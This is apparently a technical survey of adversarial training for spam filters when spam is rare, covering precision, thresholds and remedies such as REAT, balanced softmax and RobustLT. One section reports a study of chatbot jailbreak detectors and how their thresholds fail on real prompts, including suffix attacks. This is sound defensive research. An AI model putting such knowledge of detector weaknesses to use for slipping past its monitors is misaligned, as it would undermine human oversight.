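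The formula is simpler in terms of odds. The odds that a flagged message is spam equal $R/F$ times the odds that any given message is spam. The ratio $R/F$ is about 330 for ordinary BERT and 120 for the adversarially trained version. Adversarial training divided the odds that a flagged message is spam by 2.7 at every rate of spam, but this lowers precision noticeably only when spam is uncommon.

Small errors in measuring the false-positive rate also have large effects on precision. The 0.30% figure is based on 15 false alarms, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.17% to 0.49%. At 1% spam, the precision of ordinary BERT could therefore be between 67% and 86%.

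Whether adversarial training is worth its false alarms depends on how many spammers alter their messages. Suppose a phone company handles 100,000 messages, of which 1,000 are spam. Adversarial training would add about 515 false alarms, however much of the spam was altered. It would also catch about 582 more spam messages if all the spam contained look-alike letters, but only about 56 more if a tenth did. Many operators would reject adversarial training in the second case, because blocking a one-time passcode can lock a customer out of a bank account.

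The actual rate of spam is uncertain. Salman and Islam cite rates of 13.4% in a collection of messages from 2012 and 35% from an SMS statistics website. Both figures are well above 1%, though rates could differ greatly between countries and networks.

The table holds recall and the false-positive rate fixed and varies only the share of spam in the traffic. It shows how much worse a filter performs in use when spam is rare, but it is not evidence about adversarial training on skewed data, because more than a third of the messages BERT trained on were spam. A filter trained on data with 1% spam might have had quite different recall and false-positive rates.

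Salman and Islam recommend combining several filters and flagging a message if any one of them flags it. They combined the BERT model trained on two attack types with two simpler models, which raised recall on spam with look-alike letters from 79.7% to 88.6%. The combination flagged 2.9% of legitimate messages, so its precision would be only about 25% if 1% of messages were spam. Most of those false alarms probably came from one of the simpler models, which flagged 2.9% of legitimate messages on its own. Requiring all three filters to agree would reduce false alarms but would catch only 20.6% of spam with look-alike letters. When the attack is known in advance, training BERT on it gives higher recall than either combination and fewer false alarms than the first.

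### Thresholds set on curated data

The precision formula is accurate only if the false-positive rate used in it is accurate, and a rate measured on test data may not hold in use. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in *Beyond AUROC* for jailbreak detectors, which look for prompts written to make a chatbot break its safety rules. They tested four detectors that use the internal numbers of the chatbot's language model and a simpler one that measures how unusual the wording is. The experiments covered four language models and twelve families of attack.

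For each detector, Tehabsim and colleagues set the threshold so that it flagged 5% of 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They applied the same thresholds to harmless prompts from real chatbot users. A detector called MTK, which compares each prompt with 1,600 stored examples, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of these users' prompts, depending on the language model. On a second collection of real prompts, the false-positive rate was above 5% for 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and language model.

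The failure occurred because real users' prompts are written differently from Dolly prompts. The small number of Dolly prompts was not the cause, since equally small samples of real prompts gave MTK better thresholds. MTK's stored examples also included other Dolly prompts, which made the curated test prompts look unusually harmless.

The table shows MTK's results with Llama-2, one of the four language models. The detection rates are averages over the twelve attack families. The last column gives the precision, calculated with the precision formula, for traffic in which 1% of prompts are attacks, spread evenly over the families.

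| Prompts used to set the threshold | Intended false-positive rate | Rate on real prompts | Attacks detected | Precision at 1% attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curated | 5% | 23.6% | 96.5% | 4.0% |
| From real users | 5% | 5.4% | 57.0% | 9.6% |
| From real users | 1% | 1.4% | 12.5% | 8.3% |

With the curated threshold, MTK seems to catch nearly every attack, but it also flags almost a quarter of harmless prompts. Setting the threshold on real prompts brings the false-positive rate close to the intended level, but the detector then misses many attacks. Lowering the false-positive rate further, to 1.4%, does not improve precision, because the detection rate falls even faster.

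A detector can usually score attacks above harmless prompts and still miss most attacks at a low false-positive rate. With Llama-3, MTK gave a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless prompt 96% of the time, but it detected only 17% of attacks when the intended false-positive rate was 1%. At that rate, none of the four detectors that read internal numbers detected more than 42% of attacks on average with any of the language models.

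Recall can also change abruptly with a small change in threshold. For one family of attacks that add a suffix to the prompt, MTK with Llama-2 detected 11% at a false-positive rate of 5.4% and 100% at 7.6%. Comparing the recall of an ordinary and an adversarially trained filter could therefore be almost meaningless if their false-positive rates differed by only about two percentage points. Experimenters would need to match those rates closely, using traffic like that the filter will handle in use.

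None of these detectors had undergone adversarial training, but one experiment resembles text augmentation. MTK stores equal numbers of harmless and malicious examples. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the 800 malicious ones with examples of the suffix attack, then reset the threshold. With Llama-3, detection of that attack rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. Replacing the same 200 with ordinary malicious prompts changed almost nothing. The number of malicious examples stayed constant, so the gain must have come from their content. In most of the text experiments above, by contrast, the extra positives may themselves have had an effect.

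The same replacement failed with Mistral, another language model. Detection of the suffix attack fell from 43.8% to 32.4%, and average detection of the other families fell from 47.2% to 9.5%. Ordinary malicious prompts also reduced detection with Mistral, but by much less for the other families. Adding examples of a known attack can therefore make a detector worse at catching both that attack and others, even when the classes are balanced. The mechanism may be specific to MTK, which looks for prompts whose internal numbers follow an unusual pattern and does not learn a boundary between harmless and malicious prompts.

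### Spam from later years

Real spammers also change their messages over time, in ways that no attack program fully reproduces. Salman and Islam split their messages at random into training and test sets, so both sets cover the same years. In *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* (2025), Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues instead trained filters on old emails and tested them on later ones.

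Their adversarial training is a game in which the filter's designer moves first and the spammer replies. The spammer controls a few training emails, whose original embeddings are $x_1^0, \ldots, x_m^0$, and changes them to $X = (x_1, \ldots, x_m)$ to make the filter give them the wrong label. The designer solves

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{X \in S(\theta)} F(\theta, X),$$

where $F$ is the filter's loss on the unchanged and modified emails together. $S(\theta)$ contains the spammer's best replies to a filter with parameters $\theta$, chosen from those that keep every email similar enough to its original:

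$$\frac{x_i \cdot x_i^0}{\lVert x_i\rVert\,\lVert x_i^0\rVert} \ge \delta.$$

The left-hand side is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. If several replies suit the spammer equally well, the designer assumes the spammer will choose the one that harms the filter most.

Benfield and colleagues use a fake security alert to show why the similarity limit is needed. A rewording that kept the meaning had a similarity of 0.992 to the original and evaded a simple filter. A string of meaningless letters had a similarity of only 0.735 and evaded the filter more convincingly. Without a limit, a spammer would choose the meaningless string, and the filter would train on messages that nobody would send. A limit of 0.9 excludes the string, but cosine similarity is only a rough check on meaning because the modified embeddings need not correspond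 to any actual email.

The unrestricted alternative comes from *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers. Its spammer generates artificial emails by choosing how often each feature, such as a particular word, appears, instead of starting from real emails.

For the main test, Benfield and colleagues trained on the earliest 2,000 messages in a collection of 68,338 emails from 1993 to 2006. They divided the rest into eight test sets by year, in which the share of spam ranged from 20.7% to 39.4%. They wanted a score that would treat both classes alike despite these differences, so they chose P4, which combines four measures. Two of these are precision and recall. The others are the share of legitimate mail that the filter passes and the share of passed mail that is legitimate. Sitarz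 (2022), in *Extending F1 metric, probabilistic approach*, defines P4 as their harmonic mean, which works out as

$$P_4 = \frac{4\,TP\,TN}{4\,TP\,TN + (TP+TN)(FP+FN)}.$$

$TP$ and $FN$ are the numbers of spam messages caught and missed, and $TN$ and $FP$ are the numbers of legitimate messages passed and flagged. A filter that flags everything has no true negatives and scores zero, but its F1 score in the year with the most spam would be 0.57.

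P4 still depends on the class mix. A filter with 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate would score 0.86 in the year with the least spam and 0.90 in the year with the most. F1 would vary more, from 0.79 to 0.88. P4 falls steeply at much lower rates of spam. In Sitarz's example with 0.5% positives, the same recall and false-positive rate give a score of 0.15. P4 can compare two filters on the same year's mail, but a decline from one year to the next could partly reflect a change in the proportion of spam. It also does not show whether a higher score comes from catching more spam or raising fewer false alarms.

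The ordinary filter's score generally declined on later emails. Both the restricted and unrestricted games produced filters that beat it every year. The restricted game also did best on a second collection of genuine and fake Amazon reviews, where the ordinary filter did not decline over time. An older game model, which penalises the distance the spammer moves each message, beat the ordinary filter in many of the email years but struggled to beat it on the reviews.

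These comparisons make the game models look better than they would in use, because they show the best setting for each test year. Benfield and colleagues tried twelve combinations of the similarity limit and the number of modified emails, and an engineer could not know in advance which would work best on next year's mail. Letting the spammer modify ten emails worked best in 2001 and 2006 but worst in 2002 and 2003.

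A fairer test used fixed settings and 100 random starting points for each. The median filter stayed close to the ordinary one. The largest reported distance between their yearly P4 scores, over all years combined, was 0.021, so the scores differed by at most about 0.02 in any single year. The similarity limit mainly made the results more consistent. Most starting points gave similar filters with the limit, whereas the unrestricted game needed many attempts to find a good one. The loosest limit, 0.9, had the lowest median score.

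It is also unclear how much weight the modified emails had in training. The main formula adds the losses of all emails, which would give two modified emails very little influence among 2,000. The formulas in the appendix average the loss on each group separately, so two modified emails together count as much as all the unchanged ones, equivalent to $\alpha = 0.5$. If both were spam and 30% of the unchanged emails were spam, spam would have 65% of the total weight. A control that gave two unmodified spam emails the same weight would show how much of the small improvement came from anticipating the spammer.

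## Remedies that have been tried

If adversarial training leaves a filter weak on rare spam, an engineer can change the training data, the loss, the size of the perturbations or the decision threshold. Researchers have tested most of these changes on photo datasets with ten or more classes. Two of the studies below used text, but neither included attacks on its classifiers. Unless stated otherwise, the image results are for CIFAR-10 with an imbalance ratio of 50 and attacks of size 8/255.

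### Rebalancing the adversarial examples

The most direct change to the data is to choose how many adversarial examples each class supplies. In text augmentation, the engineer only has to decide which messages to rewrite. *Alleviating the Effect of Data Imbalance on Adversarial Training* proposes REAT (re-balancing adversarial training), which instead balances the classes that the network mistakes adversarial examples for. After training on skewed data, these are mostly common classes.

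After each pass through the data, REAT counts how many adversarial examples the network assigned to each class. In the next pass, classes with low counts get a larger weight in the loss that the attack maximises, which should push more adversarial examples towards rare classes. As published, the formula cannot have this effect, because it multiplies an example's whole loss by a positive number. This doesn't change the sign of any entry in the gradient, and the usual signed-gradient attack uses only those signs. REAT's code may apply the weight differently.

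REAT also adds a term that separates the features of rare classes from those of other classes, and it trains with the balanced softmax loss. The table lists the gain from each addition, averaged over three runs.

| Adversarial training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 51.3% | 27.7% |
| Balanced softmax | 67.0% | 31.2% |
| Balanced softmax, reweighted attack | 67.5% | 31.7% |
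| Full REAT, with feature separation | 67.3% | 32.1% |
| Standard, on balanced data of the same total size | 73.0% | 37.8% |

Balanced softmax accounts for 3.4 of the 4.4 points that REAT gained under attack. The reweighted attack added half a point, about the size of the standard errors. For each network, the researchers used the training checkpoint that was most robust on the test images, so all the figures are probably a little too high.

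The gap between REAT and training on balanced data widens from 2.3 points at an imbalance ratio of 10 to 8.3 at a ratio of 100. The paper concludes that imbalance does more harm than a shortage of data. But the balanced set also has far more images of the rare classes, which changing the loss cannot supply. At a ratio of 50, it has about 1,400 images of each class, while the skewed set has 100 of the rarest.

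REAT's aim makes little sense for a spam filter. With only two classes, an altered spam message can only be mistaken for legitimate mail, and an altered legitimate message only for spam. Suppose the training data hold 1,000 spam and 9,000 legitimate messages, all altered. Even if the filter recognised every spam message, it would have to mistake 4,000 legitimate ones for spam to label half of the adversarial examples as spam. Training would then prepare the filter mainly for changes that make legitimate mail look like spam, which spammers don't make.

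### Keeping every negative

When spam examples are scarce, one way to balance the data is to discard most of the legitimate mail. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) tested whether this is a good idea in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the numbers a language model computes internally while it processes a text. In the main spam test, the probes learned to recognise spam in the Enron collection from one layer of Gemma-2-9b. The study concerned scarcity, so it included no attacks or adversarial training.

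Each probe learned from 1 to 150 spam emails and either an equal number of legitimate emails or 1,750. The table shows the average change from using all 1,750 instead of an equal number, for the five probe designs that ranked emails best. Recall is measured at a false-positive rate of 1%. The ranking score is the probability that a probe scores a random spam email above a random legitimate one.

| Spam emails in training | Test messages | Change in ranking score | Change in recall |
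|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | Enron emails | +0.045 | +9.3 points |
| 50–150 | Enron emails | 0.000 | +1.5 points |
| 1–10 | SMS | +0.012 | −3.1 points |
| 50–150 | SMS | −0.011 | −5.9 points |

Adding legitimate emails helped most when spam was scarcest. Two of the four probe types used a class-balanced loss, so the extra emails could help those probes characterize legitimate mail better without reducing the influence of the spam examples.

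The SMS results suggest that adding legitimate emails to the training data could make a filter worse at catching adapted spam. The extra legitimate emails made these probes, which had trained only on email, slightly worse at catching spam in an unfamiliar style. Rewritten spam is also unfamiliar, though it differs from the original emails in other ways than SMS spam does. The task was easier than real filtering, because Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only emails that the language model could already classify correctly when asked.

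They also asked another language model to write more spam, based on one to ten real examples. Doubling the number of spam emails this way raised recall by 10.4 points on average, about as much as doubling it with real ones. Increasing it ten or twenty times made performance worse, especially when they started with very few real emails. Some of the generated emails were nearly alike, and the probes may have learned the style of the model that wrote the emails. An engineer who makes twenty adversarial rewrites of each of five spam messages could run into the same problem.

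Repeating rare examples instead of generating new ones lowered accuracy in a test on images. Wu and colleagues adversarially trained a network that saw every class equally often, which meant showing it the same few rare images repeatedly. Accuracy fell from 28.2% to 24.3% under AutoAttack and from 62.3% to 58.6% on clean images, probably because the network had memorised the repeated images.

### Correcting the scores

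Reweighting the loss did little for very rare image classes because the networks had not separated them from the common ones. Balanced softmax, which contributed most of REAT's gain, works differently. During training, it multiplies each class's share of the prediction by the class's size:

$$L = -\ln\frac{n_y\,e^{z_y}}{\sum_i n_i\,e^{z_i}}.$$

Here $z_i$ is the network's score for class $i$, $n_i$ is the number of training examples in that class, and $y$ is the correct class. The multiplication favors common classes during training, so the network learns higher scores for rare classes to compensate. At test time the multiplication is removed, but the higher scores remain.

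Training a filter on 1,000 spam and 9,000 legitimate messages shifts its log-odds toward legitimate mail by $\ln 9$, or 2.20. Balanced softmax removes this shift, which has the same effect as lowering the filter's spam threshold by 2.20. Unless the loss also changes what the network learns, balanced softmax only moves the threshold in a two-class filter.

Wu and colleagues' comparison of remedies supports this view. They applied corrections during adversarial training, in one extra pass at the end, or after training had finished.

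| Correction | When applied | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 62.3% | 28.2% |
| Larger weights for rare classes | During training | 64.3% | 29.0% |
| Balanced softmax | During training | 74.5% | 30.6% |
| Larger weights, final layer only | One extra pass | 71.7% | 28.3% |
| Lower scores for common classes | After training | 74.3% | 30.5% |

Balanced softmax and the correction after training gave almost the same results, although the correction does not change the network. Most of the effect of balanced softmax here therefore came from changing the decision rule.

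### Adding margins

Wu and colleagues designed RoBal to change the features as well as the thresholds. It requires the score of the correct class to beat the others by a margin, so an attacker should have to shift the scores further to change the prediction. Part of the margin is the same for every class, and part depends on class size. RoBal also compares only the directions of the feature and weight vectors, because common classes in an ordinary network tend to have longer weight vectors, which biases decisions towards them.

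With scores corrected after training, raising the uniform margin from 0 to 0.2 increased accuracy under AutoAttack from 30.5% to 32.0%. Clean accuracy fell from 76.0% to 74.8%. Both figures were lower at a margin of 0.3 than at 0.2. The term that depends on class size mainly replaced the correction. When this term was strong, the network scored 74.7% on clean images and 31.0% under attack without any correction, compared with 75.5% and 31.2% for a network with only the uniform margin and the correction.

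Some of RoBal's apparent robustness came from a weakness in the test. RoBal scales its vectors to a fixed length, which leaves projected gradient descent with very small gradients. *Alleviating the Effect of Data Imbalance on Adversarial Training* describes a simple workaround, in which the attacker multiplies the network's scores by ten while searching. This lowered RoBal's accuracy under projected gradient descent from 38.5% to 33.5%. Under AutoAttack it scored 31.1% in the same experiments, no better than balanced softmax alone.

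### Training in two stages

Wang, Guo and colleagues, in *TAET* (2025), criticise balanced softmax for relying on class sizes. A class can have many images and still be easy to attack, as cats are in CIFAR-10. They also find that with balanced softmax, robustness peaks after about 25 passes through the data and then declines. Their method, also called TAET, starts with the usual cross-entropy loss to get stable early progress. It then switches to adversarial training with a loss that has three parts:

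- the average of the class losses, with every class counting equally
- the average squared distance of each class's loss from that mean
- the sum of the squares of each class's share of the total loss.

Suppose a filter's mean loss is 1.2 on spam and 0.3 on legitimate mail. The first part is 0.75, the second about 0.20 and the third 0.68. If the loss on legitimate mail rose to 1.2, the second part would fall to zero and the third to 0.5, its minimum for two classes. The second and third parts would thus reward the filter for getting worse at recognising legitimate mail, and only the first, which would rise to 1.2, would penalise it. Whether this happens in practice depends on the weights given to the three parts, so anyone using the method on a filter should monitor its false-positive rate.

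Wang, Guo and colleagues also propose measuring balanced robustness, which is accuracy under attack averaged over the classes. For a spam filter when only spam is attacked, this is the average of recall on the attacked spam and the share of legitimate mail that passes. A filter that never flags anything scores 50%, however rare spam is. Balanced robustness still gives a one-point rise in the false positive rate the same weight as a one-point drop in recall, although the rise in false positives would be worse for most mail filters.

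### Larger perturbations for rare classes

The two-class models show that training with larger perturbations for the rare class can cancel the imbalance, provided that the classes are far enough apart. Zhang and colleagues turned this idea into a method called RobustLT, which can be added to other kinds of adversarial training. It sets the perturbation size for class $y$ to

$$\epsilon_y = (1-\lambda)\,\epsilon + \lambda\,\epsilon\,\frac{\sqrt{\ln K_y}}{\sum_{y'} P(y')\sqrt{\ln K_{y'}}},$$

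where $K_y$ is the size of the largest class divided by that of class $y$, $P(y')$ is the share of class $y'$ in the training data, and $\lambda$ controls how much the sizes differ. The average perturbation over all training examples stays at $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon$ = 8/255 and $\lambda = 0.5$, the most common of the ten classes gets 4/255 and the rarest about 16/255. RobustLT also increases all the perturbations gradually from zero, to keep the adversarial examples from changing too abruptly early in training.

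Zhang and colleagues added RobustLT to six existing methods. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack over all classes.

| Adversarial training method | Without RobustLT | With RobustLT |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26.2% | 27.5% |
| Also perturbing the network's parameters | 27.5% | 27.6% |
| REAT | 27.1% | 30.0% |
| TAET | 27.9% | 29.6% |
| RoBal | 28.9% | 31.0% |
| Balanced softmax with data augmentation | 34.6% | 37.5% |

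RobustLT improved the robustness of every method, though one improved very little. Clean accuracy also rose, for example from 58.3% to 61.6% with standard adversarial training. Setting $\lambda$ too high reduced robustness. The best method without RobustLT was balanced softmax with data augmentation, which generates varied copies of the training images. Its lead over REAT and TAET may be due as much to the augmentation as to the loss.

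Results from different papers are hard to compare. REAT scored 33.4% in its own paper with the same type of network and the same class ratio, but 27.1% in these tests. RoBal fell from 33.1% to 28.9%. Choosing the best network by its score on the test images may explain part of the difference. These differences are larger than any gain in the table, so only comparisons within a single study are informative.

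RobustLT's formula does not carry over well to two very unequal classes. Zhang and colleagues considered two classes only in their theory, with different perturbation sizes from those in the formula. For a filter, the square roots cancel and the formula reduces to

$$\epsilon_{\text{legitimate}} = (1-\lambda)\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon_{\text{spam}} = \left(1-\lambda+\frac{\lambda}{p}\right)\epsilon,$$

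where $p$ is the share of spam. With $\lambda = 0.5$, spam gets a perturbation of $5.5\epsilon$ when it makes up 10% of the data and $50.5\epsilon$ when it makes up 1%. An embedding shifted that far would probably no longer resemble the original message. An engineer could set the two sizes directly instead. Setting the one for legitimate mail to zero gives one-sided training, which suits a filter whose opponents change only spam.

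### A text classifier that combines two remedies

*AutoTail-BSFGM* (Xiang, Yang and Shen, 2026) combines rebalancing with embedding perturbation to train a text classifier that sorts Chinese scientific abstracts into 67 disciplines and titles into 13 broader categories. The method shifts the scores of the rarer classes during training if the data are skewed enough, adds a small amount of balanced softmax loss, and perturbs the embeddings of every example with the fast gradient method.

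They measured performance only on unchanged text, so they did not test resistance to attack. The table compares the method's test results with those from ordinary training of the same language model, MacBERT. They held back the test set until they had fixed the design. Balanced accuracy gives every class equal weight.

| Task | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, combined | Balanced accuracy, ordinary | Balanced accuracy, combined |
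|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts, 67 classes | 69.4% | 69.9% | 65.0% | 65.6% |
| Titles, 13 classes | 82.5% | 82.4% | 74.5% | 75.7% |

The gains are small. For titles, accuracy on the rarest group of classes rose by 2.1 points, or four more correct predictions out of 189 over three training runs. Accuracy on the middle group fell by 2.2 points. Overall accuracy on this test set did not differ significantly for either task. A significant result on a separate validation set of abstracts (p = 0.023) is weaker than it seems, because the calculation treats the three runs on each abstract as independent observations.

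Xiang and colleagues did not test the method with any of its parts removed, and they list such tests as future work. The score shift and balanced softmax are both designed to favour rare classes, so they could account for the improvement in balanced accuracy on their own. The embedding perturbation is the main reason training took 1.6 to 2 times as long, and if it contributed nothing, most of that extra time was wasted. The study does suggest that embedding perturbation can be combined with rebalancing on skewed text without much harm to clean accuracy.

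### Resetting the threshold

Several of these remedies work partly by making the network more likely to choose a rare class. In a filter, an engineer can get the same effect without retraining by lowering the threshold. As in the two-feature model, this can turn an apparent loss of recall into a gain. But a new threshold is unlikely to make a filter robust. The closest equivalent for ten classes, the correction that Wu and colleagues applied after training, did little to improve accuracy under attack.

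To reset the threshold, the engineer runs the finished filter on legitimate messages it was not trained on and sorts them by score. For a false-positive rate of 1% on 10,000 messages, the engineer sets the threshold just below the 100th highest score. The attack is run after the reset, because attack programs usually stop as soon as a message gets past the filter and would stop at the wrong score if the threshold changed later. Recall on the attacked spam can then be compared with that of any other filter set to the same false-positive rate.

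The legitimate messages have to come from the traffic the filter will handle, since the thresholds that Tehabsim and colleagues set on curated prompts failed on real ones. There also have to be enough messages. With 200, a 1% false-positive rate depends on the two highest scores, while with 10,000 the uncertainty is about 0.2 percentage points either way.

The shortage of spam doesn't hinder this step, because it uses only legitimate mail, which is plentiful. The shortage does make estimates of recall imprecise. If a filter catches 40% of 80 attacked spam messages, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 29% to 51%, so a difference of ten points between two filters could easily be chance.

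### A four-way comparison

An engineer can find out whether adversarial training helps a particular filter by training four versions of it.

| | Without rebalancing | With rebalancing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | A | B |
| Adversarial training | C | D |

A and B should receive a plain duplicate of a spam message wherever C and D receive a rewritten one. All four filters then have the same number of spam messages, so any difference between A and C, or between B and D, comes from the rewriting. B and D could be rebalanced with a loss that gives both classes equal total weight, calculated after the copies have been added. The engineer then sets each filter's threshold to the same false-positive rate, chosen in advance, and runs a new attack against each one, because reusing messages that fooled A would favour the other three.

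Training should be repeated with several random seeds, which change the starting parameters and the order of the data. Suppose that D's attacked recall differs from B's by −6, −2, −5, −3 and −4 percentage points over five seeds. The mean difference is −4, with a 95% confidence interval from −6 to −2. With three seeds and the same spread, the interval would run from about −8 to almost zero. These intervals reflect variation in training but not in the choice of test messages, since every seed uses the same ones. Repeating the calculation on random resamples of the original spam messages, with all versions of a message kept together, would account for both sources of variation.

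The clearest evidence against adversarial training would be D catching less attacked spam than B, with the whole interval for the difference below zero. Both filters would have the same class weights, amount of spam and false-positive rate, so the rewritten examples must have made D worse at telling attacked spam from legitimate mail. If C also did worse than A, rebalancing would not have been the cause.

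If C does worse than A but D does better than B, the imbalance was the problem and rebalancing solved it. If C does worse than A only at the thresholds learned in training, resetting the thresholds is enough. If B and D perform equally well, and the interval for their difference is narrow enough to rule out a useful gain, adversarial training has done no harm but is not worth using.

If the interval includes both a large gain and a large loss, the engineer cannot tell whether the remedy helps or hurts. This may be the most likely outcome when there are few spam messages. The engineer would then need to test on more attacked spam, because extra seeds cannot make up for a small test set.
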